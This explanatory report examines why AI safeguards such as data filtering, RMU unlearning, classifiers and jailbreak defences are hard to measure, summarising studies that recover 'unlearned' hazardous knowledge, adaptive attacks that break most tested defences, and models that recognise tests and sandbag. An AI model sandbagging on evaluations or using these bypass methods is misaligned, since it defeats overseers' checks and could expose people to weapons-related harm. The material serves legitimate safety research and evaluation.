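# Deploying AI safeguards whose effect cannot be measured

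## What is a safeguard whose effect cannot be measured?

In AI safety, a safeguard is any measure people take to reduce harm from an AI system. Some safeguards change the model itself, the trained network that turns an input into an output. Others put checks around the model or limit what it can access. Developers usually apply several at once, and they worry most about a few severe harms: help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and damage that an AI system does on its own while carrying out a task. Nobody can confidently say how much harm many of these safeguards prevent, but laboratories often apply them anyway.

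### The main kinds of safeguard

The earliest safeguard in a model's development is data filtering, in which a developer removes documents on topics such as weapons development before training so that the model never learns the material. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, described its members' practice in a 2025 report and named two difficulties. Knowledge that helps someone modify a pathogen also helps people develop vaccines, and a model can sometimes piece together a dangerous ability from harmless-looking documents that the filter left in.

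Unlearning has the same purpose but comes after training. The developer trains the model further, or edits its internal structure, so that it no longer holds or uses the chosen knowledge. This avoids retraining the model from the start, but the Frontier Model Forum still lists unlearning as exploratory because further training on a small dataset may bring the knowledge back.

A classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It is meant to keep people from getting at knowledge that remains in the main model. Its main target is misuse, including jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. A user may get past it by splitting a dangerous request into steps that look innocent.

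In steering, the developer adds to or subtracts from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes between input and output, while the model runs. Developers often use steering to change the model's own conduct. For instance, if a pattern of activations goes with deceptive answers, subtracting that pattern may make deception less common. In the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe related methods that remove a concept such as violence from a model's internal representations. They note that people with the skill to retrain the model can often undo the change.

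Sandboxing matters most for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment with limited access to networks, files and outside tools. It should contain the damage if the other safeguards fail, but it doesn't make the model better behaved.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) identifies five practices currently used against weapons-related misuse and cyberattacks, including testing before release. Developers use test results when deciding whether to release a model and when designing its other protections, so a flawed test weakens both.

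### Failed, untested and unmeasured safeguards

People who call a safeguard "unproven" may mean quite different things by it.

People who say that a safeguard's effect cannot be measured may mean that it failed a sound test, but a safeguard that fails against one threat may still be useful against another. Unlearning in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, comes close to failing in this sense. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers reversed it by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. Those results show that it fails against an attacker who can retrain the model, but it may still work against someone who only types questions. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) judge in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that current unlearning methods do suppress harmful abilities in most situations.

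Or they may mean that a test exists but nobody has run it. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, looked at 20 organisations that report on how they manage AI risks. According to Bengio and colleagues, it found that few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real outcomes. Other studies found that leading firms often had no system for connecting actual incidents to their safety documents. Some of that checking would be difficult, but much of it is record-keeping. Safeguards like these should be tested, and the obstacle is a lack of money, time or will.

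An unmeasured safeguard is the hard case, because no available test reliably shows how much it reduces the harm. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the field lacks reliable ways to assess the training that should give models acceptable goals and behaviour. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra adds that when a company reports good scores, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the model to game the benchmark. A larger testing budget does not solve this, because nobody yet knows which test to fund.

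Testers can show that a safeguard can fail even if they cannot measure its effect. One repeatable, successful attack is enough, but a long run of unsuccessful attacks is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works.

### Why the tests fall short

One reason a safeguard's effect can't be measured is that the harm it is meant to prevent is rare. If one conversation in ten million comes from someone seriously trying to produce a pathogen, a developer who counts disasters before and after switching on a classifier will probably count zero both times. The count would be the same whether the classifier stopped the year's only dangerous user or did nothing.

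Attackers also adapt, so a fixed set of old attacks doesn't measure how well a safeguard protects against new ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions a finding that putting a harmful request into the past tense could get around a model's safety training. A test set written before anyone thought of this trick would have contained no such requests, and a vulnerable model could have passed it perfectly.

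Another difficulty is test recognition, a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Asking more questions may not help. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that if a model settles on one strategy once it infers that it is being tested, all its answers together can carry no more information about its safety than that strategy does. A thousand clean answers might then amount to a single observation. Statistical methods from educational testing offer a partial remedy. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used them to analyse eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models and could detect a naive kind of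 sandbagging, but it is unclear whether such methods would catch a subtler kind.

Last, a test usually measures a stand-in for the harm. Evaluators can't test a bioweapons safeguard by having people try to build bioweapons, so they count refusals or correct answers to virology questions. Medical researchers have the same problem and call the stand-in a surrogate endpoint. The stand-in can stay the same while the harm changes. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure*, recommends that readers of a safety evaluation ask what the evaluators measured and which claims that supports; a refusal rate often supports only quite narrow claims.

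### What a thousand clean tests show

The problem of rare harms has an exact form. A laboratory draws n dangerous requests at random from some fixed population of requests, sends them to a model with a classifier, and sees no failures. Let p be the true failure rate over that population. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So:

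(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.3%. A service that received a million such requests could let 3,000 through, which would still be consistent with the laboratory finding no failures. To lower the bound to one in a million, the laboratory would need about three million clean tests.

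This arithmetic works well when failures are fairly common and nobody is trying to cause them. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies it to a controller for a simulated robot, where about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show, at 90% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%.

Measuring a safeguard's effect is harder than bounding a failure rate, because it means telling the rate with the safeguard from the rate without it. Kaur, who works at a security firm's research laboratory, calculates how strongly a clean result, with no harm observed, supports the claim that a safeguard has halved the harm rate. The example uses 520 prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench benchmark. For someone who starts at even odds between a harm rate of 1% and half that, a clean result should cut the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%, which is strong evidence. If the two rates are one in 1,000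 and one in 2,000, the same result cuts it only to about 44%. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot shift the odds by a factor of two once the harm rate is below roughly 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that weapons-related harms fall below that line, since their true rates are in dispute and largely unmeasured.

All these figures assume that the test inputs represent the inputs the safeguard will receive in use. The 3/n bound applies to the average over the population that the laboratory sampled. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses simulations that draw at random from 4,961 recorded sessions with a coding assistant, so the whole population of uses is known in advance. A developer might approximate this favourable case for ordinary customers, but has no such list for attackers, who do not pick their inputs at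 random.

Suppose a classifier misses one phrasing in every 10,000. A thousand random tests will overlook the flaw about nine times in ten, and the laboratory will then correctly report that the failure rate over the population it sampled is probably below 0.3%. The true average is 0.01%. But an attacker who tries variations and watches which ones get furthest can find the phrasing. From then on the attacker uses only that phrasing, and the classifier fails every time. If the attacker posts it online, anyone who reads the post can do the same. The laboratory's bound applies only to random requests, whereas the attacker chooses requests deliberately, and each attempt depends on the results of the last.

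Kaur makes the general point that a harm rate depends on the method of attack, the scoring rule and the sampling as well as on the model. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, a 2026 paper that develops statistical certificates for AI agents, similarly warns that the main risk is people reading the certificates as unconditional claims of safety, when they depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

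A laboratory can gather evidence of safety by using a red team, a group of skilled attackers who try to find a system's weaknesses. If a red team would break an unsafe system nine times in ten and a safe one only one time in ten, then by Kaur's calculation one unsuccessful campaign gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark aimed at a one-in-1,000 harm. But those success rates are illustrative. To use the argument, a laboratory has to know how often its red team would have broken an unsafe version of the same system, which is itself hard to measure for a new model with new defences.

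### The International AI Safety Report and the evidence dilemma

The broadest review of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and its advisory panel includes nominees from over 30 countries. The report's Second Key Update, published in November 2025 and focused on safeguards, concluded that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. Attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time at prompt injection, which means feeding a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards, although the success rate had been falling. Those figures came from developers and cover models released up to July 2025, so they are weak evidence of how strong today's defences are. The update's explanation for the missing evidence is less dated. Developers replace models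 so quickly that evaluators struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions, and the field has few shared measures of how well safeguards perform.

In the 2026 edition, published in February, Bengio and colleagues assess safeguards by type. They rate input and output filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but vulnerable to some attacks. They also consider sandboxing effective, though it limits what an agent can do. They approve of data filtering with reservations about errors and scale, and rate unlearning lower because it can be fragile and can disturb other abilities. These are judgements in words, with no estimate of how much harm each measure prevents. The underlying problem is what the edition calls the evaluation gap, meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves in use.

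Later work is more favorable to data filtering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that emerging research has shown that filtering can build strong safeguards into a model. Ziosi and colleagues add that the benefit seems to hold more for complex fields such as science and engineering than for simple tendencies such as toxic language. The evidence therefore varies considerably between safeguards, and it can improve.

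Policymakers, though, often have to decide before conclusive evidence arrives. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks and the remedies arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each found that their tests could not rule out that a new model might help someone create biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, all three released their models with stronger safeguards as a precaution. The companies were unsure how large the danger was, and there was little evidence on how much such safeguards reduce it.

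A laboratory in that position has three options. It can apply the safeguard without knowing what it achieves, and accept that it will cost money and block some legitimate requests. It can release the model without the safeguard, on the view that the safeguard may do nothing and could make people careless. Or it can withhold the model until someone devises a reliable test of the safeguard, and give up whatever good the model would have done in the meantime. The question is which option it should choose, and how much that depends on the safeguard and the harm.

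## Can removal of dangerous knowledge be verified?

Training a model to refuse dangerous questions, or putting a classifier in front of it, leaves the answers in the model, and a new jailbreak may extract them. Unlearning and data filtering aim to produce a model whose weights, the numbers it acquires in training, contain no dangerous knowledge for a jailbreak to retrieve.

Researchers have found several ways to show that removal failed, but so far no way to prove that it succeeded. Even so, removal ought to be easier to measure than resistance to jailbreaks. Testers tend to overestimate that resistance because they can't try every jailbreak in advance, whereas checking whether a model still holds a particular fact seems more manageable. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, favour aiming for removal partly for this reason.

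### How RMU works

The best-known unlearning method for hazardous knowledge is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with a test of hazardous knowledge that many later studies use.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which later layers use in their calculations. RMU changes the hidden states that hazardous text produces.

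The developer starts with a forget set of texts on the hazardous topic, such as research papers on dangerous pathogens, and a retain set of ordinary writing, such as Wikipedia articles. The developer also keeps an unaltered copy of the model.

Next the developer picks a layer and generates a random direction, u, for its hidden states. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), u is a vector of length one with randomly drawn entries, which the developer multiplies by a constant, c. The result, cu, means nothing to the model, and it stays the same throughout the training. The developer then adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

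L = ‖h(x_f) − cu‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

The model being changed produces the hidden state h(x_f) for a token of hazardous forget text and h(x_r) for a token of ordinary retain text. The unaltered copy produces h₀(x_r) for the same retain token. The first term shrinks as the hidden states for forget text approach the meaningless vector cu. The second shrinks as the hidden states for retain text approach those of the unaltered copy. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains that this should preserve the model's other abilities. The constant α sets the weight of the second term.

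After this training, any passage about pathogens should send much the same noise to the model's later layers, while the model should process a cake recipe almost as it did before. But the formula doesn't measure whether the facts have been removed. A model could satisfy it by learning to detect the topic and produce noise while still storing the facts.

### How the WMDP test scores success

The test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which has 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing real weapons knowledge, the experts who wrote the questions asked about material that leads up to it or lies close to it. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, though one with a high score may still be unable to put the facts together. To check whether the public questions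 were a good proxy, they also tested models on 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning with another of their methods.

The tester scores a model by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and counting the most likely letter as its answer. This works even if the model would refuse to answer the question in conversation.

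By this measure RMU looks very successful. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, after RMU had been applied to it. It scored 29.9% on the biology questions, compared with 64.4% for the original model and 25% for guessing. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, fell only one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%.

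A score near 25% is a little suspicious, however. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. A model that had lost only its knowledge of biology could still use cues like answer length to do better than chance. A fall to 30% suggests that RMU also disrupts how the model handles the questions, as one would expect from a method that fills its hidden states with noise.

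### What researchers recovered in 2024

Łucki and colleagues consider unlearning to have failed if there is even one way to recover much of the knowledge without teaching it to the model again. They gave themselves full access to the model's weights and activations, which RMU's designers had not assumed an attacker would have.

RMU did badly by this standard. Brief further training on ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material, raised the model's biology score from 29.9% to 61.6%. When the researchers left the weights unchanged and altered the activations as the model ran, the score reached 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. Such an alteration seems unlikely to supply hundreds of biology facts, so RMU had probably left most of them in the weights.

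The researchers also trained the original model in the ordinary way to refuse the same kinds of question. This lowered its score to 27.9%, and the ten examples raised it back to 57.0%. So RMU was, if anything, easier to undo than refusal training. RMU did better when the researchers tried to read answers from the model's intermediate layers, which gave a score of 31.8% for the RMU model and 48.2% for the one trained to refuse. They concluded that current unlearning methods largely obscure hazardous knowledge rather than erase it.

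*unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an intervention that removes much of the noise from an RMU model. The model then became mostly coherent again on hazardous topics and recovered much of its knowledge, but not all of it. RMU may therefore do some damage to the stored facts as well as adding noise.

These results matter most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one has the access that Łucki and colleagues had. Even where RMU still hinders people who can only type questions, it is the same kind of obstacle as refusal training, so a laboratory could not claim that the knowledge was gone.

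### Testing for facts without reteaching them

If a relearning test retrains an unlearned model on papers about pathogens, the papers may teach it the answers, so a higher score doesn't prove that the model still had the knowledge. Earlier testers tried to avoid this problem by using very few examples or by counting the training steps a model needed. But nobody knows what number of steps would distinguish a fact the model still had from one it had lost and learned again.

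Deeb and Roger have a neater solution, which uses facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They apply unlearning to all the facts and divide them at random into two sets. An attacker retrains the model on the first set, T, and the tester then measures its accuracy on the second, V. T typically has 628 facts and V has 157.

Suppose the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948 is in T, the facts used for retraining, and the first Moon landing in 1969 is in V, the facts used for testing. A model that has lost both dates will relearn the first during retraining, but that won't help it recover the second. If it then gets the Moon landing and most of V right, it must have kept those dates, and retraining on T only undid whatever stopped it from giving them. Because the facts are independent, the attacker can retrain at length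 without teaching the model the answers in V.

Behind the experiment is an exact definition of removal. Let Y be the true answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if and only if the mutual information between the new weights and the answer is zero:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

In other words, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on V as a proxy. They report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining.

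They tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. One of the other methods trains the model away from the correct text, and the second trains it on wrong answers. They tuned each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. When they made RMU strong enough to ruin the model's general accuracy, retraining on T still brought back most of the dates.

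The 88% overstates the share of facts that survived, because a model that knew nothing would still guess a quarter of the answers correctly. If the original model scored 65% after retraining, that model's recovery rate would be about 38%. Even allowing for guessing, 88% means most of the knowledge was still there.

The test can also suggest that unlearning worked. Deeb and Roger taught a model randomly generated birthdays for invented people and then tried to make it forget them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Guessing alone gives at least 25%, so those two methods seem to have removed the birthdays, perhaps because facts added late in training are easier to remove. Studies that measure unlearning on such facts will therefore tend to overstate how well it works, since the dangerous knowledge in a real model comes mostly from its original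 training.

Deeb and Roger note that a model could pass their test and still contain the information. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some of the facts (T) might not bring back the rest (V), even though they were still there. Some methods are designed to make retraining harder, so a model might seem to have forgotten when it had only become slower to retrain. Deeb and Roger tried one such method and recovered the information after searching widely enough for the right training settings. The test also works only for unrelated facts. It cannot check whether a model has forgotten how to write code, because that skill cannot be divided into two unrelated halves.

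### The objection that these tests are inconclusive

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) doubt that the recovered answers show that the knowledge was still in the model. They argue that an attack may add new information to the model, and that the outcome may depend on the format in which the tester asks for answers.

In the first experiment, researchers tested a model on questions about fictitious authors. The dataset was created after the model's release, so the model could not have known the answers. Yet when they trained it on questions about some of the authors, it also got better at questions about the others. The authors are unrelated, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess. A tester who saw the same improvement in a model that had undergone unlearning would probably have concluded that the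 knowledge had never been removed.

They then looked at optimised prompts. Łucki and colleagues had used a computer search to find a string of 100 tokens which, placed before each question, raised the RMU model's biology score to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues work out how much information such a string could carry. Each token is one of about 32,000, so:

100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

Specifying one of four answers takes two bits. The biology test has just under 1,300 questions, so the answers to 55% of them take about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, which the string is long enough to hold.

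That shows only that the string could contain the answers. To find out whether a string can carry information in practice, they trained a small model on the test until it had memorised the answers, then used that model and seven of the questions to search for a string. The string raised the score of the original model, which hadn't had the extra training, from 39.9% to 53.8%. The conditions were favourable for getting answers into the string, because the search used a model that knew nearly all of them. But Łucki and colleagues also guided their search with a model that knew many of the answers, the original Zephyr, so something similar could have happened there.

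The complaint about format is based on the gap between two scores. With the optimised string, the RMU model scored 53.9% when the testers counted the most likely letter as its answer, but 26.3% when they had it write out an answer and checked the text. Similarly, retrained models came close to the original model's score when judged by letters, but recovered much less when judged by the probability of the full text of each answer. This was especially true if the unlearning method was negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model away from the hazardous answers.

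Feng and colleagues found the same problem with memorisation detectors, which search for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given text. They tried three answer formats, and each gave a different result for how well unlearning had worked. With one format, the NPO model appeared to contain more knowledge than it had before unlearning.

An evaluation can therefore err in either direction. If the attack supplies the answers, the tester will think unlearning failed when it may have worked. If the model does poorly in the only format tried, the tester may think unlearning worked when a different format would have brought the answers out. Feng and colleagues recommend limiting how much information an attack can add and testing a model in all the ways people will use it. They tried only a few unlearning methods on academic datasets, which is enough to show that the flaws exist but not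 how common they are.

The objection most weakens the 2024 evidence from optimised prompts, whose effect nearly vanished when the model had to write out its answers. It also weakens the results from brief retraining. Ten examples cannot teach a model much biology, but they might restore its skill at multiple-choice questions more than its knowledge. Feng and colleagues did not test the altered activations, but that result also depends on multiple-choice scores.

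Deeb and Roger's design holds up best because they built it to avoid adding information. They also took a model that had never seen the invented birthdays and retrained it on T, and it never got more than 31.2% of V right. But they ran that check only on the birthdays. For the biology questions they relied on removing overlapping items, and the experiment with fictitious authors shows that shared patterns can survive such filtering. They also tested with multiple-choice questions, although they had done the unlearning on ordinary prose. The historical dates are the most convincing case, since a model can't gain by picking the longest answer when every answer is a year. So the finding that the methods of 2024 left most facts in place looks sound, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

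### Resistance and damage in the work of 2026

Testers can avoid the argument over formats by inspecting the model itself. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues argue that testers should check the weights for traces of a concept as well as checking the model's outputs. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* applies standard unlearning methods to a two-layer network small enough for researchers to read its stored knowledge directly, which nobody can yet do with a large model.

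Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, settle for a coarser sign. They measure how sensitive a model's predictions are to each of its weights on a given body of text, C. If ℓ(x) is the model's error in predicting a text x, the sensitivity for weight θᵢ is the average of the squared gradient:

Fᵢ(C) = average over x in C of (∂ℓ(x)/∂θᵢ)²

The model's sensitivity is measured before and after unlearning on three kinds of text: the hazardous text, closely related text that the model should still handle, and unrelated text from Wikipedia. Each change is expressed as a percentage of the original sensitivity. A precise unlearning method would change the sensitivity on the hazardous text and have almost no effect on the other two.

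Then they retrained the unlearned models to see how much of the lost accuracy came back. These are some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with one method as an example of each outcome:

| What unlearning did | Change on hazardous text | Change on unrelated text | Accuracy regained by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing (RSV, a variant of RMU) | 0.03% | 0.23% | At most 0.6 points for any such method |
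| Changed mainly the target area (RMU) | 7.05% | 0.24% | 27.4 points |
| Wrecked the model (gradient ascent) | 4.17% | 15.26% | At most 1.2 points for any such method |

The last column alone, where RMU ranks worst, does not show which methods resist relearning. RSV regained nothing because it had removed nothing. The model treated with gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the forget set, regained almost nothing because it was badly damaged. Its accuracy had fallen to chance on the hazardous questions, and its general accuracy had also dropped sharply. TRIAGE uses these accuracy changes to distinguish resistance to relearning from damage. None of the methods that made a substantial but contained change resisted well, and they regained between 6 and 30 points.

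An ordinary test of general knowledge would also have exposed the wrecked models, and Ataee and Triantafillou found that the two kinds of evidence agreed closely on general knowledge. Related subjects are harder to judge. RMU cut the model's accuracy by 48% on the hazardous questions and by 28% on virology, college biology and computer security, so the model also lost a good deal of legitimate knowledge. For several other methods, the evidence from the weights suggested more harm to related subjects than the model's answers did, and the researchers cannot say which is right. They do not treat a large change in sensitivity as proof of removal, because a model that hides its knowledge may also show one.

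At least one new method does better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, set out to explain why unlearning is so easy to reverse. A model's hidden states vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along most others. Xiao and colleagues found that standard methods mostly change the few directions with high variation, which many texts share, so retraining on related text soon pushes them back. In their simplified mathematical model, the fraction of the change along direction k that T steps of retraining reverse is roughly:

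1 − exp(−aσₖ²T)

Here σₖ² is the variance along that direction and a is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 95% of the change along the high-variance direction, it has reversed about 3% along the low-variance one. Xiao and colleagues therefore designed a method that makes its changes outside the high-variance directions.

On Deeb and Roger's test, a model treated with RMU scored 26.7% on the biology questions before retraining and 49.8% afterwards. In the best result with the new method, which was combined with two other techniques, the model scored 22.8% before retraining and 26.4% afterwards. General damage does not explain these low scores, because the model still scored 64.5% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% for the original model. The RMU model's MMLU score had dropped to 45.5%.

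That is much stronger evidence of removal than anyone had for RMU in 2024, but it has gaps. The general score is weak evidence about knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The outcome is also sensitive to one of the method's settings, and with a poor choice the biology score climbed back to 36.7%. RMU also looked robust until other researchers designed attacks against it, as has often happened with defences against jailbreaks. Xiao and colleagues themselves warn developers against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee.

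### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

Data filtering avoids part of the problem, because a model that was never trained on a document cannot retain hidden knowledge from it. The developer still cannot be sure how much dangerous material the filter missed, or how much of the removed material the model can infer from the rest of its training data. An attacker can also train an open-weight model on the removed material, so the protection depends partly on how much work that takes.

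O'Brien and colleagues addressed these questions by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter first searched every document for terms taken from papers on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two such terms and went straight into the training data. The filter had two versions. The stricter one discarded all the remaining documents, about one in twelve of the total. The other sent some of them to a classifier and kept those that the classifier rated harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

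The researchers also trained a model of the same design on the unfiltered data, so the models they compared differed in little except the filter. Studies of commercial models usually lack such a comparison. The researchers dropped test questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they added a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

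The filtered models also resisted relearning more than ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models on up to about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 training steps, and the models still showed substantial resistance. Further training on Wikipedia articles was enough to weaken a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's activations on harmful material much as RMU does. The same articles didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, so an attacker would have to find the hazardous material to restore the knowledge.

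These results are only partly reassuring. The longest retraining runs took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which a well-funded group could easily exceed. The models were also small, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the biology questions. A much more capable model might infer some of what the filter removed, as the Frontier Model Forum has warned.

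A more immediate weakness is that a filtered model can use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. This matters for AI agents, which can search the web and read what they find. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, so the two safeguards partly covered each other's gaps. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who retrained the model and also supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model adds less danger in such cases, since a person who can search for the information could read it without the model's help.

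### When the dangerous knowledge is a skill

O'Brien and colleagues mostly tested whether a small model could recall specialised facts, which a model usually won't know if it has never read them. Hacking depends much more on programming skill and an understanding of how software works. A model can learn both from ordinary code, which no developer could filter out of its training data and still sell a coding assistant.

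Filtering might achieve little. Suppose a laboratory leaves cyberattack material out of a new model's training data. The model scores 80% on a hacking test, compared with 90% for an otherwise identical model trained without the filter and 30% for the laboratory's previous model.

Filtering would have had a small effect here compared with the general progress from one model to the next. Without the filter, the score would have risen by 60 points instead of 50. The filtered model would still be far more useful for attacks than the previous one. The laboratory also could not tell from the scores whether the remaining skill came from ordinary code or from cyberattack material that the filter had missed, and Deeb and Roger's test does not help with skills.

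The scores would not show how much harm the filter prevents, either. Suppose an attack needs ten steps in a row and the model's chance of completing each one equals its test score. The chance of completing the attack would fall from about 35% to about 11%, a worthwhile reduction. If the attacker can retry each failed step a few times, most of that reduction disappears. How freely an attacker can retry depends on the target's defences, which the test does not measure.

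If the laboratory then published the model's weights, anyone could retrain the model on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that this could take considerable effort, but their figures may not carry over to a much larger model and a different subject. The difficulty of retraining would hardly matter in this example, because the filter left most of the ability in place and an attacker who restored the rest would gain only 10 points.

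## What do claims of jailbreak resistance establish?

If a dangerous ability stays in a model, the developer has to rely on refusal training and classifiers to keep people from using it. Developers usually cite one number, the attack success rate, as evidence that these defences work. A low rate has often turned out to reflect weak attacks more than a strong defence. Testers have also begun to measure the time or money needed to get past a defence, and by that measure some safeguards have improved a great deal.

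### How testers score a defence

To calculate an attack success rate, testers take a list of harmful requests, combine each one with jailbreaks that others have already published, and send the results to the defended model. They then use a grader, usually another language model, to identify the answers that give real help. If 1,000 attempts produce 20 such answers, the rate is 2%.

That 2% could mean that the defence blocks attacks or that the attacks were weak. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reused a sample of prompts that people had written while trying to break one of the company's systems. Against a model with no safety training, the attack success rate was still only about 16%, probably because the attackers had changed the questions so much. With ordinary safety training it was about 14%, so the training stopped about one in eight of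 the attacks that would otherwise have worked, not the 86% that the second figure alone might suggest. Adding classifiers cut the rate to 0.5%, a large reduction from the undefended 16%.

A comparison like this shows whether the attacks on the list were any good, but the list still leaves out new attacks. Let s(a) be the share of harmful requests on which an attack a succeeds, and let L be the list of attacks that the testers tried. Then:

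max s(a) over attacks in L ≤ max s(a) over all possible attacks

The testers know only how often the attacks they tried succeeded, so they have a minimum for how vulnerable the system is but no maximum. The actual vulnerability can be especially far above that minimum if the developer trained the defence on the same published attacks that the testers use, since the defence may then have learned to recognise little besides those attacks.

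### Twelve defences under stronger attack

A defence can be much weaker than its original test results suggest. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to break it, using plenty of computing power. Their automated attacks were adaptive, which means that a program used the defended system's response to each attempt to improve the next one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

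Quite different kinds of defence failed in this way. The failure rates of two defences that add protective text to the model's prompt rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%. For a model trained on known attacks, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four filters that check text for signs of an attack failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. A defence that relies on a check hidden from attackers failed 76% of the time against an attack designed without knowledge of the check, and 95% of the time once the attackers knew how it worked.

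Only two of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf. The two jailbreak defences did no better than the rest. One, a specially optimised prompt, failed 98% of the time. The other, circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues had weakened with Wikipedia articles, failed every time.

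Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. In the scenarios where they compared methods directly, the fixed attacks never succeeded, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the participants collectively succeeded in every case. A developer who runs only automated attacks, even adaptive ones, will therefore miss weaknesses that people can find. The result doesn't show that a typical person would beat the program, because it compares the best efforts of hundreds of people with one program.

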